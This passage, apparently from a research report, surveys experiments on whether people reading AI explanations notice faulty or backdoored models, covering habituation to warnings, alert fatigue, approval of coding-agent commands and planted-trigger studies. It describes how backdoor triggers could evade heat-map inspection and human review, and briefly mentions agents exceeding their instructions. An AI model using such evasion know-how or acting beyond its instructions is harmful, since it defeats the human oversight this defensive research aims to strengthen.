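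*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) provides clearer evidence that explanations can worsen performance. In two experiments simulating a chocolate factory, participants inspected moulds for faults with the help of an AI, and a highlight marked the area that had contributed to its decision. The highlights helped when they marked the fault, but when they marked an intact area of a faulty mould, participants spent less time searching the rest of the mould, looked at the fault less often and performed worse.

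The misplaced highlights did harm because these participants relied on them. Baniecki and Biecek describe attacks that disguise explanations. An attacker who could do this to the stop-sign model might make its heat map highlight the edge of the sign. Someone who read that heat map carefully might then be less likely to notice the sticker than someone who looked only at the photograph.

### Explanations with meaningless content

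People can look at an explanation without using it. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested whether the content of explanations affected the decisions of three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed past purchases from a large online retailer, whose model gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves purchases that score below 500 and rejects those above 617, and analysts review most of the ones in between. They can approve a purchase, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

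The experiment had seven conditions with 500 purchases each. In the first, the analysts saw only the details of each purchase. In the second, they also saw the model's score. The other five added an explanation listing six features. Three of these used real feature attribution methods (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME). The last two were controls, one listing features picked at random and the other listing features with no plausible connection to fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the buyer's internet address.

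The researchers mainly measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. They estimated that, for a purchase worth v dollars, approving a fraud costs 3v and rejecting a legitimate purchase costs 0.8v. The second figure combines a 50% chance of losing the sale with a 10% chance of losing future purchases worth 3v (0.5v + 0.1 × 3v). Approving a legitimate purchase earns 4v, including the customer's future purchases. The average times below include ten minutes for each purchase that an analyst escalated.

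| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost (%) | Average time (seconds) | Accuracy (%) | Fraud caught (%) | Escalated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 5.9 |
| Details and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 2.2 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 3.2 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 2.8 |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 2.6 |
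| With random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 1.2 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 1.6 |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding real explanations did not reduce the revenue lost, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the analysts performed very similarly with the meaningless explanations and the real ones.

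Nevertheless, the analysts had evidently read enough of the meaningless explanations to tell that something was wrong. They were less confident in their decisions than with real explanations, and they rated the available information much lower. They rated it lower even than when they had the same purchase details and score but no explanation. However, noticing the problem did not lead them to escalate more purchases.

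The irrelevant features resemble what a backdoor might produce. If an attacker had planted a rule that lowered the risk score of any purchase made at a particular second of the minute, an accurate explanation of a triggered purchase would list the seconds as an important feature. The analysts repeatedly saw features like this and gave them low ratings. In the chain of steps for the stop-sign model, they had read the explanation and noticed something odd, but they did not act on it. They could escalate a purchase but had no obvious way to report a suspicious model. They may also have assumed that strange explanations were part of the experiment.

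In interviews afterwards, one analyst said that if an explanation did not make sense, they would stop using the explanations and work faster. That is sensible with a bad tool, but if the model had a backdoor, the analyst would stop looking at the first visible sign of it. Another analyst read the explanations carefully and double-checked them. Three analysts are too few to show which habit is more common.

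The order of the conditions makes the results harder to interpret. The analysts saw the TreeSHAP explanations before the other kinds and the meaningless ones last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations. The figures for fraud caught also cast some doubt on the idea that the explanations' content made no difference. The analysts caught 49.3% of the fraud with the score alone, but only 29.9% with the irrelevant features. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, or roughly 75 in each condition, and chance alone would seldom produce such a large gap between groups of that size. The irrelevant features may have misled the analysts, or the analysts may have become more willing to approve purchases as the experiment went on.

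Another way to test how deeply people think about explanations is to measure whether they learn from them. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) reports three experiments on this. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions but learned nothing, even when they had to make their own choice first. People who saw only an explanation and had to decide for themselves made better decisions and also learned. They seem to have thought harder about the explanation when they could not just take the AI's answer. Withholding the answer may therefore help people notice an odd explanation, but few products that give recommendations could work that way.

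### Why a backdoor attracts little attention

In several of these experiments, people looked more closely when the AI's answer differed from what they expected. Similarly, web users more often wanted explanations for unexpected advertisements. A backdoored model's answers to ordinary inputs don't create this surprise, so a person who agrees with them will probably only glance at the explanations.

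The experiments also made errors far more common than an attacker would. The AI was wrong in four of the 15 cases about university students and six of the 24 X-rays, and its advice was unsafe for two of the six patients with sepsis. Participants saw a bad answer within minutes and had a reason to stay alert. If only one stop sign in a million has the sticker, a driver could use the tampered model for years without seeing a wrong answer.

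Once the trigger appears, people like the intensive-care doctors have a good chance of noticing the wrong answer, because they know roughly what dose to give. Fraud analysts have less basis for judging the answer, because they review the purchases that are hardest for the model to classify.

An attacker may also be able to avoid human readers altogether. In the retailer's system, 82% of purchases score below 500, and software approves them except for a few that the retailer's own rules flag for review. If a backdoor lowered a fraudulent purchase's score below 500, the software would normally approve it and no analyst would see the explanation.

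## Experiments on habituation and warning fatigue

Most experiments on how closely people read explanations lasted a single session, so they provide little evidence about how closely people read them after seeing hundreds. Researchers have measured how repetition affects attention to security warnings, alerts in hospital software and, more recently, permission requests from AI coding agents. Attention usually declines, although most people heed some kinds of warning, particularly those that are nearly always right.

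### Not noticing and not bothering

Habituation means that people respond less to something as they see it repeatedly, without deciding to ignore it. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain that the brain forms a model of a warning the first time a person sees it. When the person later sees something similar, the brain relies on that model, and the person looks at the warning itself less. People are usually unaware of this, so asking them about it is of little use, and researchers measure habituation with brain scans or by counting eye fixations.

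Warning fatigue is a growing disregard of warnings by people who have seen many, most of them false or irrelevant. Someone with warning fatigue may see a warning clearly but dismiss it because the last fifty were useless. Researchers usually measure it by how often people override warnings, but a high override rate could also mean that most of the warnings should have been overridden. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts for doctors. Only one review gave a working definition of alert fatigue, which was the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, after allowing for other causes.

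Habituation and warning fatigue can occur together. The 20 junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described alerts they had not noticed, had only skimmed, or had found too much effort to process. A new colour might help people notice an alert, but it won't persuade someone who has correctly learned that the alerts are seldom useful.

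### Five days in a scanner and three weeks on a phone

People can start to habituate to a warning by the second time they see it. In a brain-imaging experiment whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015), activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and fell further with each repetition.

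Vance and colleagues then tested whether attention recovers between days. They scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days, at the same time each day. In each session, participants rated the severity of 40 security warnings, each shown four times for three seconds. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied, with a symbol, a red background, or a jiggling or zooming animation. The researchers also showed pictures of ordinary software, including 20 new ones each day, to distinguish habituation from general tiredness.

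The average number of eye fixations on a warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of 19%. Within a day, each repetition reduced the count by about 0.25, or about 0.76 between the first and fourth showings. Overnight the count recovered by about 0.37, roughly half of the day's decline. Brain activity also declined and partly recovered, though the researchers found no significant recovery on the last day. Attention to the changing warnings declined more slowly.

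To find out whether people also behave less safely, the researchers ran a field experiment with 102 students who used their own Android phones. Every weekday for three weeks, the students had to install and rank three apps from an online store, which the researchers secretly controlled. Before each download, the store displayed a warning that listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions that they must refuse, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. The researchers also told them in the instructions that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps that requested these permissions.

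At first, the students rejected 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. By the end, the 55 students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while the 47 whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional unchanging warning multiplied the odds of rejecting a risky app by 0.973. Over the roughly 71 warnings each student saw, that reduced the odds to about 15% of their original level, compared with about 43% for changing warnings. The odds of rejection were about 2.2 times higher when a warning came after a break of at least a day, although this estimate is less precise.

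Habituation probably caused part of the decline, because a new colour or animation gives people no reason to reconsider a warning they have judged useless. Students may also have become bored with the task, or learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app.

These students had an easier task than someone looking for tampering in explanations. They knew which four entries to look for, and 37% of the warnings contained one. A trigger would be much rarer, and the reader would not know what it looked like.

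The reader might also miss a change within a familiar layout. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw a dialog message many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% recognised the change immediately. A backdoor could produce a similar change in an explanation panel, with one strange entry in an otherwise normal display.

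### Warnings that most people heed

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed 25.4 million warnings shown in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox in May and June 2013 and counted how often people clicked through to the website anyway.

| Warning | Clicked through in Chrome | Clicked through in Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 23.2% | 7.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 18.0% | 9.1% |
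| The browser cannot verify the site's identity | 70.2% | 33.0% |

Most people heeded five of these six warnings. The warnings about malicious software and fake sites were almost always correct, but the identity warnings were often false alarms because a browser usually can't distinguish an attack from a misconfigured server.

Chrome users ignored identity warnings about twice as often as Firefox users, a difference that false alarms do not explain. Firefox let people save an exception for a site they trusted, whereas Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who visited a trusted site nine times would therefore add nine click-throughs to Chrome's total, and the repetition may also have caused warning fatigue. The Firefox figure comes from only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people testing early versions of the browser.

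Akhawe and Felt found other signs of warning fatigue in Chrome. People clicked through 81.8% of warnings about the most common identity error, which made up 56% of certificate warnings. They clicked through 57.4% of warnings about expired certificates, which were less than a third as common. They also responded more quickly to warnings about the most common error.

Chrome's identity warning had a "Help me understand" button that opened a longer explanation of the error. People clicked it in 1.6% of cases, and nobody clicked the equivalent "Technical Details" link in Firefox. These low rates suggest that explanations may be a weak safeguard, because the browser had just warned people that someone might be impersonating the site. But many of them may have recognised a familiar false alarm, and the longer explanation described the type of error without revealing whether there was an attack.

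Information appeared to have more effect in the main warning message than in a second dialog. Chrome stated the type of error in the main message, and the click-through rate varied by more than 24 percentage points between types. Firefox put the same information in a second dialog, and people who reached it proceeded at similar rates for almost every error. People are more likely to respond to a sign of tampering if an explanation shows it in the main view than if it is behind a link.

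### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Doctors override most alerts about dangerous drug combinations. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90%.

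These rates do not measure how often doctors were wrong to override an alert. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across different kinds of alert. Fatigue is a likely cause if doctors override all kinds at similar rates, however relevant the alerts are. If doctors mostly override one kind, they may have misjudged its importance, or the alert may be badly designed.

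Alerts that people usually override can still be worthwhile. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, an earlier review found that electronic prescribing with decision support reduced prescribing errors in hospitals. Explanations could also be useful even if people ignored most of them, as long as they read the few that matter. This is easier with drug alerts, because each one names the drugs involved and the doctor can judge the risk at once.

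People's responses to alerts also depend on how forcefully the software intervenes. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital whose software issues three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99%. The levels also differ in how serious the problem is, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forcefulness. An explanation beside a model's answer is probably most like a reminder, because people can carry on without responding to it.

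### A thousand false alarms for each real case

Ignoring odd explanations may be reasonable, because they rarely indicate tampering. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in every 100,000 explanations involves a trigger, and that 1% of the others look odd for harmless reasons, such as an unreliable explanation method. A reader who viewed 100,000 explanations would see one real case and about 1,000 false alarms (99,999 × 0.01).

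The probability that an odd explanation indicates tampering is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of viewings that involve tampering, d is the chance that tampering makes the explanation look odd, and f is the false-alarm rate. If p is about one in 100,000 and f is one in 100, this probability is about 0.1%, even if tampering always makes the explanation look odd (d = 1). The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for an odd explanation to be as likely to come from tampering as not.

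A person who views 50 explanations every working day would see an odd one about every two days and a real case of tampering about once in eight years. Nearly every investigation would find nothing, and the person would learn to stop investigating. Browser warnings about malicious software avoid this problem because almost all of them are correct.

Investigating alarms could still be worthwhile for an organisation. If each investigation takes ten minutes, following up 1,000 false alarms takes about 167 hours. A bank might pay for that work to find a backdoor that approves fraudulent loans, assuming the employee investigating would recognise the real case, which is far from certain. The employee also has less reason to persist, since the bank receives most of the benefit.

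### Approving an AI agent's commands

People who use AI coding agents face a similar task. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

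Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

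This experiment is one of the closest parallels to tampering, because the dangerous command was rare among routine ones and the testers had no specific reason to expect it. It also suggests that attention can fall within hours. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic published the results to justify making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The experiment also can't separate habituation from warning fatigue.

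Users' settings are clearer evidence that users deliberately avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for the most common type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

The same users were much more critical of the plans Claude presented for their approval, rejecting 39% of them. A plan may be wrong in ways that matter to the user's work, and rejecting it lets the user steer the result. People may likewise read explanations more closely when they can use them to improve an outcome they care about.

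### How far this applies to explanations

Warnings interrupt people, whereas most explanations appear only when someone opens them. People will therefore see fewer explanations and may habituate to them more slowly, but they can also stop opening them without dismissing anything. Repetition hardly matters for a customer who looks once at the page of heat maps for the stop-sign model, but it matters more for a driver whose car displays a heat map at every sign. If that driver began by reading half of the heat maps, and the rate fell in the same proportion as the testers' refusals, the driver would eventually read about one in seven.

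Explanations also vary more than warnings do. Each heat map shows a different photograph, which might slow habituation in the same way as changing a warning's appearance. But the panel, the colours and the general pattern stay the same, and the experiment with the changed dialog suggests that people can miss new content in a familiar layout.

The larger problem may be that most explanations tell people nothing they need to know. Spillner and colleagues found that people spend much less time on a model's advice when it agrees with them. A driver who stops reading heat maps because they always highlight the sign is responding sensibly to experience. This would be closer to warning fatigue than to habituation, and redesigning the display would not fix it.

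People may lose interest in explanations partly because of their experience with other software. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini, 2023) describes experiments in which people who recognised a warning from a trusted website were less likely to read a similar one elsewhere. People could therefore ignore an explanation panel the first time they see it if it resembles a cookie notice.

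Studies that track people's attention to explanations over several weeks are hard to find. The field study of advertisements lasted four weeks, but it measured whether people wanted explanations rather than how much attention they paid to them. The evidence from warnings makes a decline in attention likely, but it doesn't show how large or fast the decline would be.

### Remedies and their costs

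Changing a warning's appearance has the best evidence behind it, since it kept the rejection rate 21 percentage points higher after three weeks in the phone experiment. The same approach would be awkward for explanations, because a reader recognises an odd heat map partly by comparing it with earlier ones, which is harder if the colours and layout keep changing. The changes would also draw attention to every explanation equally, including the 99,999 with nothing to find.

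Showing explanations less often would give people's attention time to recover. Korka and colleagues describe guidelines in which Microsoft's usable security team advises designers to interrupt people only when necessary, and only when the interruption helps them make a better-informed choice. A heat map on a car's dashboard would not meet the second condition, because a driver approaching a junction can't investigate the model.

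Another approach, cognitive forcing, interrupts quick, intuitive judgement. For example, people may have to decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer, or wait before they can accept it. This fits an explanation of why people rely on AI too much that *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) summarises from earlier research. People weigh the mental effort of checking a suggestion against the benefit they expect, and may accept it uncritically if the effort seems too great. Designers can try to make checking easier or more rewarding, or make it harder to skip.

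Chen and colleagues compared six designs in an experiment with 108 participants, 18 for each design. Participants answered 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, again after seeing an AI's suggestion, and a third time with one of the six designs. Answering alone first did not prevent over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, participants who had begun with the right answer abandoned it in 94 of 203 cases (46%). Every group answered alone first, so doing so may still have reduced over-reliance.

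Of the six designs, the one that showed the AI's and the participant's confidence levels improved accuracy most clearly, and it took little effort to process. AI-written questions meant to make people reflect took the most effort and did not significantly improve accuracy. The groups were small, and the paper reports conflicting results on whether text or visual explanations improved accuracy. Confidence levels may also be a poor defence against tampering, because a backdoored model can assign high confidence to its planted answer.

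Forcing people to slow down takes a lot of time when tampering is rare. If there were one real case in 100,000 viewings, a ten-second pause for each explanation would add about 278 hours, and the reader might still miss that case. A hospital might accept such pauses for a few high-risk decisions, but probably not for every prediction.

An automatic check could reduce the burden by showing people an explanation only when it flags something. The check in Claude Code works on commands, not explanations, but its results illustrate the trade-off between false alarms and missed problems. A fast first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage rechecks only the flagged ones. Together they wrongly block 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. They also miss 17% of the actions in which the agent exceeded its instructions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage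 alone. These miss rates are imprecise because they are based on only 52 actions.

If an automated check on explanations had the same 0.4% false-alarm rate, a person would see about 400 false alarms for each real case. That is still a poor ratio, but reading 400 explanations takes far less time than reading 100,000. If the person found only 1% of the harmless explanations it flagged suspicious, about four false alarms would remain. The true number would probably be higher, because explanations flagged by software are more likely to look odd to people too. The person also couldn't catch cases the check missed, because they would see only the explanations it flagged.

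## Experiments in which people judge faulty models

Someone who reads an explanation closely still has to recognise that it shows a fault. The probability of 0.4 used for this in the stop-sign example was also invented. To measure how often people recognise faults, researchers have built models with known faults, given people explanations of the models, and recorded whether they rejected the model, overruled its answers or named the fault. Most of the faults were biases, bad labels or spurious cues, but one team planted backdoors.

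### Rating a classifier for release

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before, and about a quarter had no familiarity with the field. Some of the classifiers were sound, while others relied on a spurious cue that the researchers had added to the training photographs of one breed.

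Participants saw either the classifier's predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation. The first was a heat map from SmoothGrad, a method that adds random noise to copies of a photograph and averages the resulting maps. The second was a set of scores for concepts such as floppy ears. The third was a list of the training examples that had most influenced the prediction. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and did not warn the other.

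| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations gave the faulty model a median rating of 3, which neither recommends nor rejects it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective for this group. The faulty model's median rating fell below 3 only among people who had both a warning and concept scores.

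The explanations did have some effect. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a 4, and each kind of explanation lowered this to 3, a statistically significant difference. People who saw ranked examples gave the sound model a 3 as well, so the examples may simply have made them cautious. But people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the sound model one point higher than the faulty one, with or without a warning.

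The warning did not widen that gap. Among people who saw concept scores, it lowered the median rating by one point for both models, so it may have made them more suspicious in general but no better at telling the models apart. People who saw only predictions and received a warning rated the faulty model higher than the sound one. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide smaller effects. Still, a customer who hears that stop-sign models may contain backdoors could become warier of all such models, including the good ones.

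### Whether the explanations showed the fault

To find out how much the explanations revealed, Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heat maps of faulty and sound models without human readers. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to an image changed the model's answer to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time. The cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, and the images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs.

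The researchers used the structural similarity index to measure how alike two heat maps look. The index is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treat values from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and values above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the dog classifier with the tag, for four methods of drawing heat maps.

| Heat maps compared | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
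|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Sound model on a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Faulty and sound models, both on a tagged image | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Faulty and sound models, both on an untagged image | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly for the sound model, which ignored it, as for the faulty model. With the input gradient, they highlighted it slightly more for the sound model. A reader who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have had little basis for deciding whether the model relied on it. The difference was larger for hand X-rays, where integrated gradients scored 0.67 for the faulty model and 0.46 for the sound one.

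The blurred background was much harder to detect. The heat maps' similarity to a map of the blurred area was between 0.29 and 0.35 for dogs and as low as 0.13 for X-rays. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection by heat maps could therefore choose a trigger that changes the whole background instead of adding an object.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps for untagged images do not reveal an unknown cue. Their figures are hard to interpret. The two models' heat maps had similarities of about 0.4, which count as weak on their scale, so the maps did differ, but two sound models might differ just as much.

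Concept scores were useful only to someone who already knew which cue to test for. Significance tests detected reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested for that cue, but the researchers could not distinguish the faulty model from the sound one by comparing scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints.

One way to check a ranked list of training examples is to see what share of the top examples belong to the same class as the input. That share rose in models that relied on a cue, so a faulty model could look more trustworthy than a sound one. To find the fault, a user would have to start with an image containing the cue and notice that the top training examples contained it too.

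In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected to Adebayo and colleagues' measures. They tested the measures on artificial heat maps, some ideal and some only random noise. On the measure for a known cue, the ideal heat maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. The scores for heat maps, influential examples and concepts also have different units, so they don't show which kind of explanation reveals more.

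Cardozo and colleagues proposed training a classifier to tell from an explanation whether a model was faulty or sound. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on images of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type and tested it on the other 30. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, D, measures how much the explanations of faulty models differ from those of sound models. It is 0 bits if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 bit if they never overlap. An ideal classifier would have an average loss of 1 − D bits, so its loss would measure how much one can learn from an explanation about whether the model is faulty. Real classifiers were not good enough for this equation to hold, so the researchers reported accuracy instead.

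| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (integrated gradients) | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts extracted from the network | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The ranges cover three cues: a small square in a corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. With three-dimensional shapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time, even when given heat maps of images that lacked the cue and belonged to unaffected classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in those heat maps that a person could use.

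These results count against the claim that explanations of ordinary inputs contain no trace of a fault, but they do not show that people can find the trace. The classifier also had an advantage that a defender would lack, because it was trained on 70 models with the same cue it later had to detect. A defender could train a classifier on many different planted triggers in the hope that it would recognise an unfamiliar one, but these experiments did not test that.

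### Clinicians with a biased adviser

In an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps keep clinicians from being misled by a deliberately biased model. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in an online survey. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

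Clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI advice, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The next six cases came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The predictions included heat maps for 226 clinicians and no heat maps for 231.

The researchers meant the biased model's heat maps to look obviously wrong. The maps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the patient's condition. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80.

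| Source of the predictions | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heat maps recovered about 2.3 percentage points, or a fifth, of the accuracy lost to the biased model. This effect was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps could have lowered accuracy slightly or recovered almost two-thirds of the loss. Without heat maps, most of the loss came from a fall in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients did not have.

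Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly and stop relying on it. The experiment measured diagnoses, so it is unclear why this did not happen. Some clinicians may not have looked at the heat maps. Others may have assumed that the model had found something meaningful in the bones, or they may have noticed the oddity and carried on, as the fraud analysts did with irrelevant features.

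These clinicians did much worse than the intensive-care doctors who rejected most of the dangerous doses. An extreme dose is easier to spot than a wrong prediction of pneumonia, which is a plausible diagnosis for someone with respiratory failure.

The setting and the choice of participants may have affected the result. Participants completed a survey instead of treating real patients, and their median age was 34, younger than average for the profession. They all made treatment decisions, and other clinicians might have understood the heat maps better. However, half of the AI predictions came from the biased model, which gave participants far more chances to notice a pattern than a rare trigger would.

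Heat maps may add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heat maps. The second increase was not statistically significant.

The heat maps in Jabbour's experiment did point to the fault. Li and Yin found in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* that people also often fail to notice when someone has altered the explanations themselves.

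### When an explanation hides a simple pattern

People with machine learning experience have trouble with heat maps, as do clinicians, who have had little reason to learn how they work. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked 43 people with such experience to compare two models for detecting buses and trains. The researchers had trained one model correctly and the other on photographs of cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses or trains. This mislabelling resembles data poisoning, although it produces a broad fault instead of a backdoor.

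Participants studied 32 example images with both models' predictions. Then, for each of 12 new images, they chose which model was more likely to classify it correctly. The researchers divided the participants into seven groups of about six people. One group saw no heat maps. The others saw maps from SmoothGrad, from another common method called Grad-CAM, or from an "oracle", either only while studying the examples or throughout the task.

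The researchers drew the oracle's heat maps by simple rules instead of using a real explanation method, so that the difference between the two models' maps always indicated the right choice. If people did not benefit from these maps, they would be unlikely to benefit from the messier maps that real methods produce.

| Heat maps | Correct choices, maps only with the examples | Correct choices, maps throughout |
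|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without heat maps chose correctly 67.8% of the time. None of the six other groups differed significantly from them, using a p-value threshold of about 0.0083 for each comparison (0.05 divided by six). People who had SmoothGrad throughout chose correctly 48.9% of the time, a difference that narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.010). With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. It is therefore weak evidence that ideal heat maps are useless, but it shows that they did not make the answer obvious.

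In their written descriptions, five of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned that one model mistook cars or other vehicles for buses and trains, compared with one of the six people without maps. But the people with oracle maps interpreted them in very different ways. One wrote, "Model A is just a bad model." A developer could reject the model based on that comment but would not know what to repair.

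In another task, the same people had to predict whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. The answer stayed the same if the model had found no bus or train in the original image. Five of the six people without heat maps described this simple pattern, compared with three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps and four of the 12 with oracle maps. The large gap between the first two groups would rarely arise by chance, even though the groups were small.

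The heat maps seem to have drawn attention away from the model's answers, where the pattern was easy to see. One participant who saw heat maps wrote that the model looked for "streaks of similar colour that form a pattern". A backdoor can also be easier to see in a model's answers than in its heat maps, at least for someone who has a few triggered inputs and notices that they all get the same answer.

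Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) similarly found that showing people the internals of models that predict house prices made it harder for them to notice the models' mistakes. The models were linear, so each predicted price was a weighted sum of features such as the size of the house, and the weights completely and accurately described how the model worked. Adebayo and colleagues, who summarise the experiment, write that people found it challenging to debug the models with this information. Better explanation methods would therefore not solve the whole problem, since people can fail to use even a complete explanation.

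### Picking out a planted trigger

Casper and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people can find a backdoor. They used three kinds of trigger to plant 12 backdoors in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley emoji turns any photograph into a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
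| A visual style applied to the whole photograph | The texture of elephant skin turns any photograph into "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| An object that is already in the photograph | A fork turns any photograph into a "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers altered one in 3,000 training photographs for each pasted picture or style, and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each object. Half of the pasted pictures and styles worked on only one category. A green star, for example, made the network classify wallets as orangutans. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

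Casper and colleagues first tried 16 feature attribution methods on photographs that contained a pasted trigger. They measured how closely each heat map matched the trigger's true position, pixel by pixel. They compared the methods with an edge detector, a filter that outlines the objects in a photograph without using the network. Most of the methods struggled to beat it. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the photograph at a time and records how the output changes, beat it consistently in both networks they tested.

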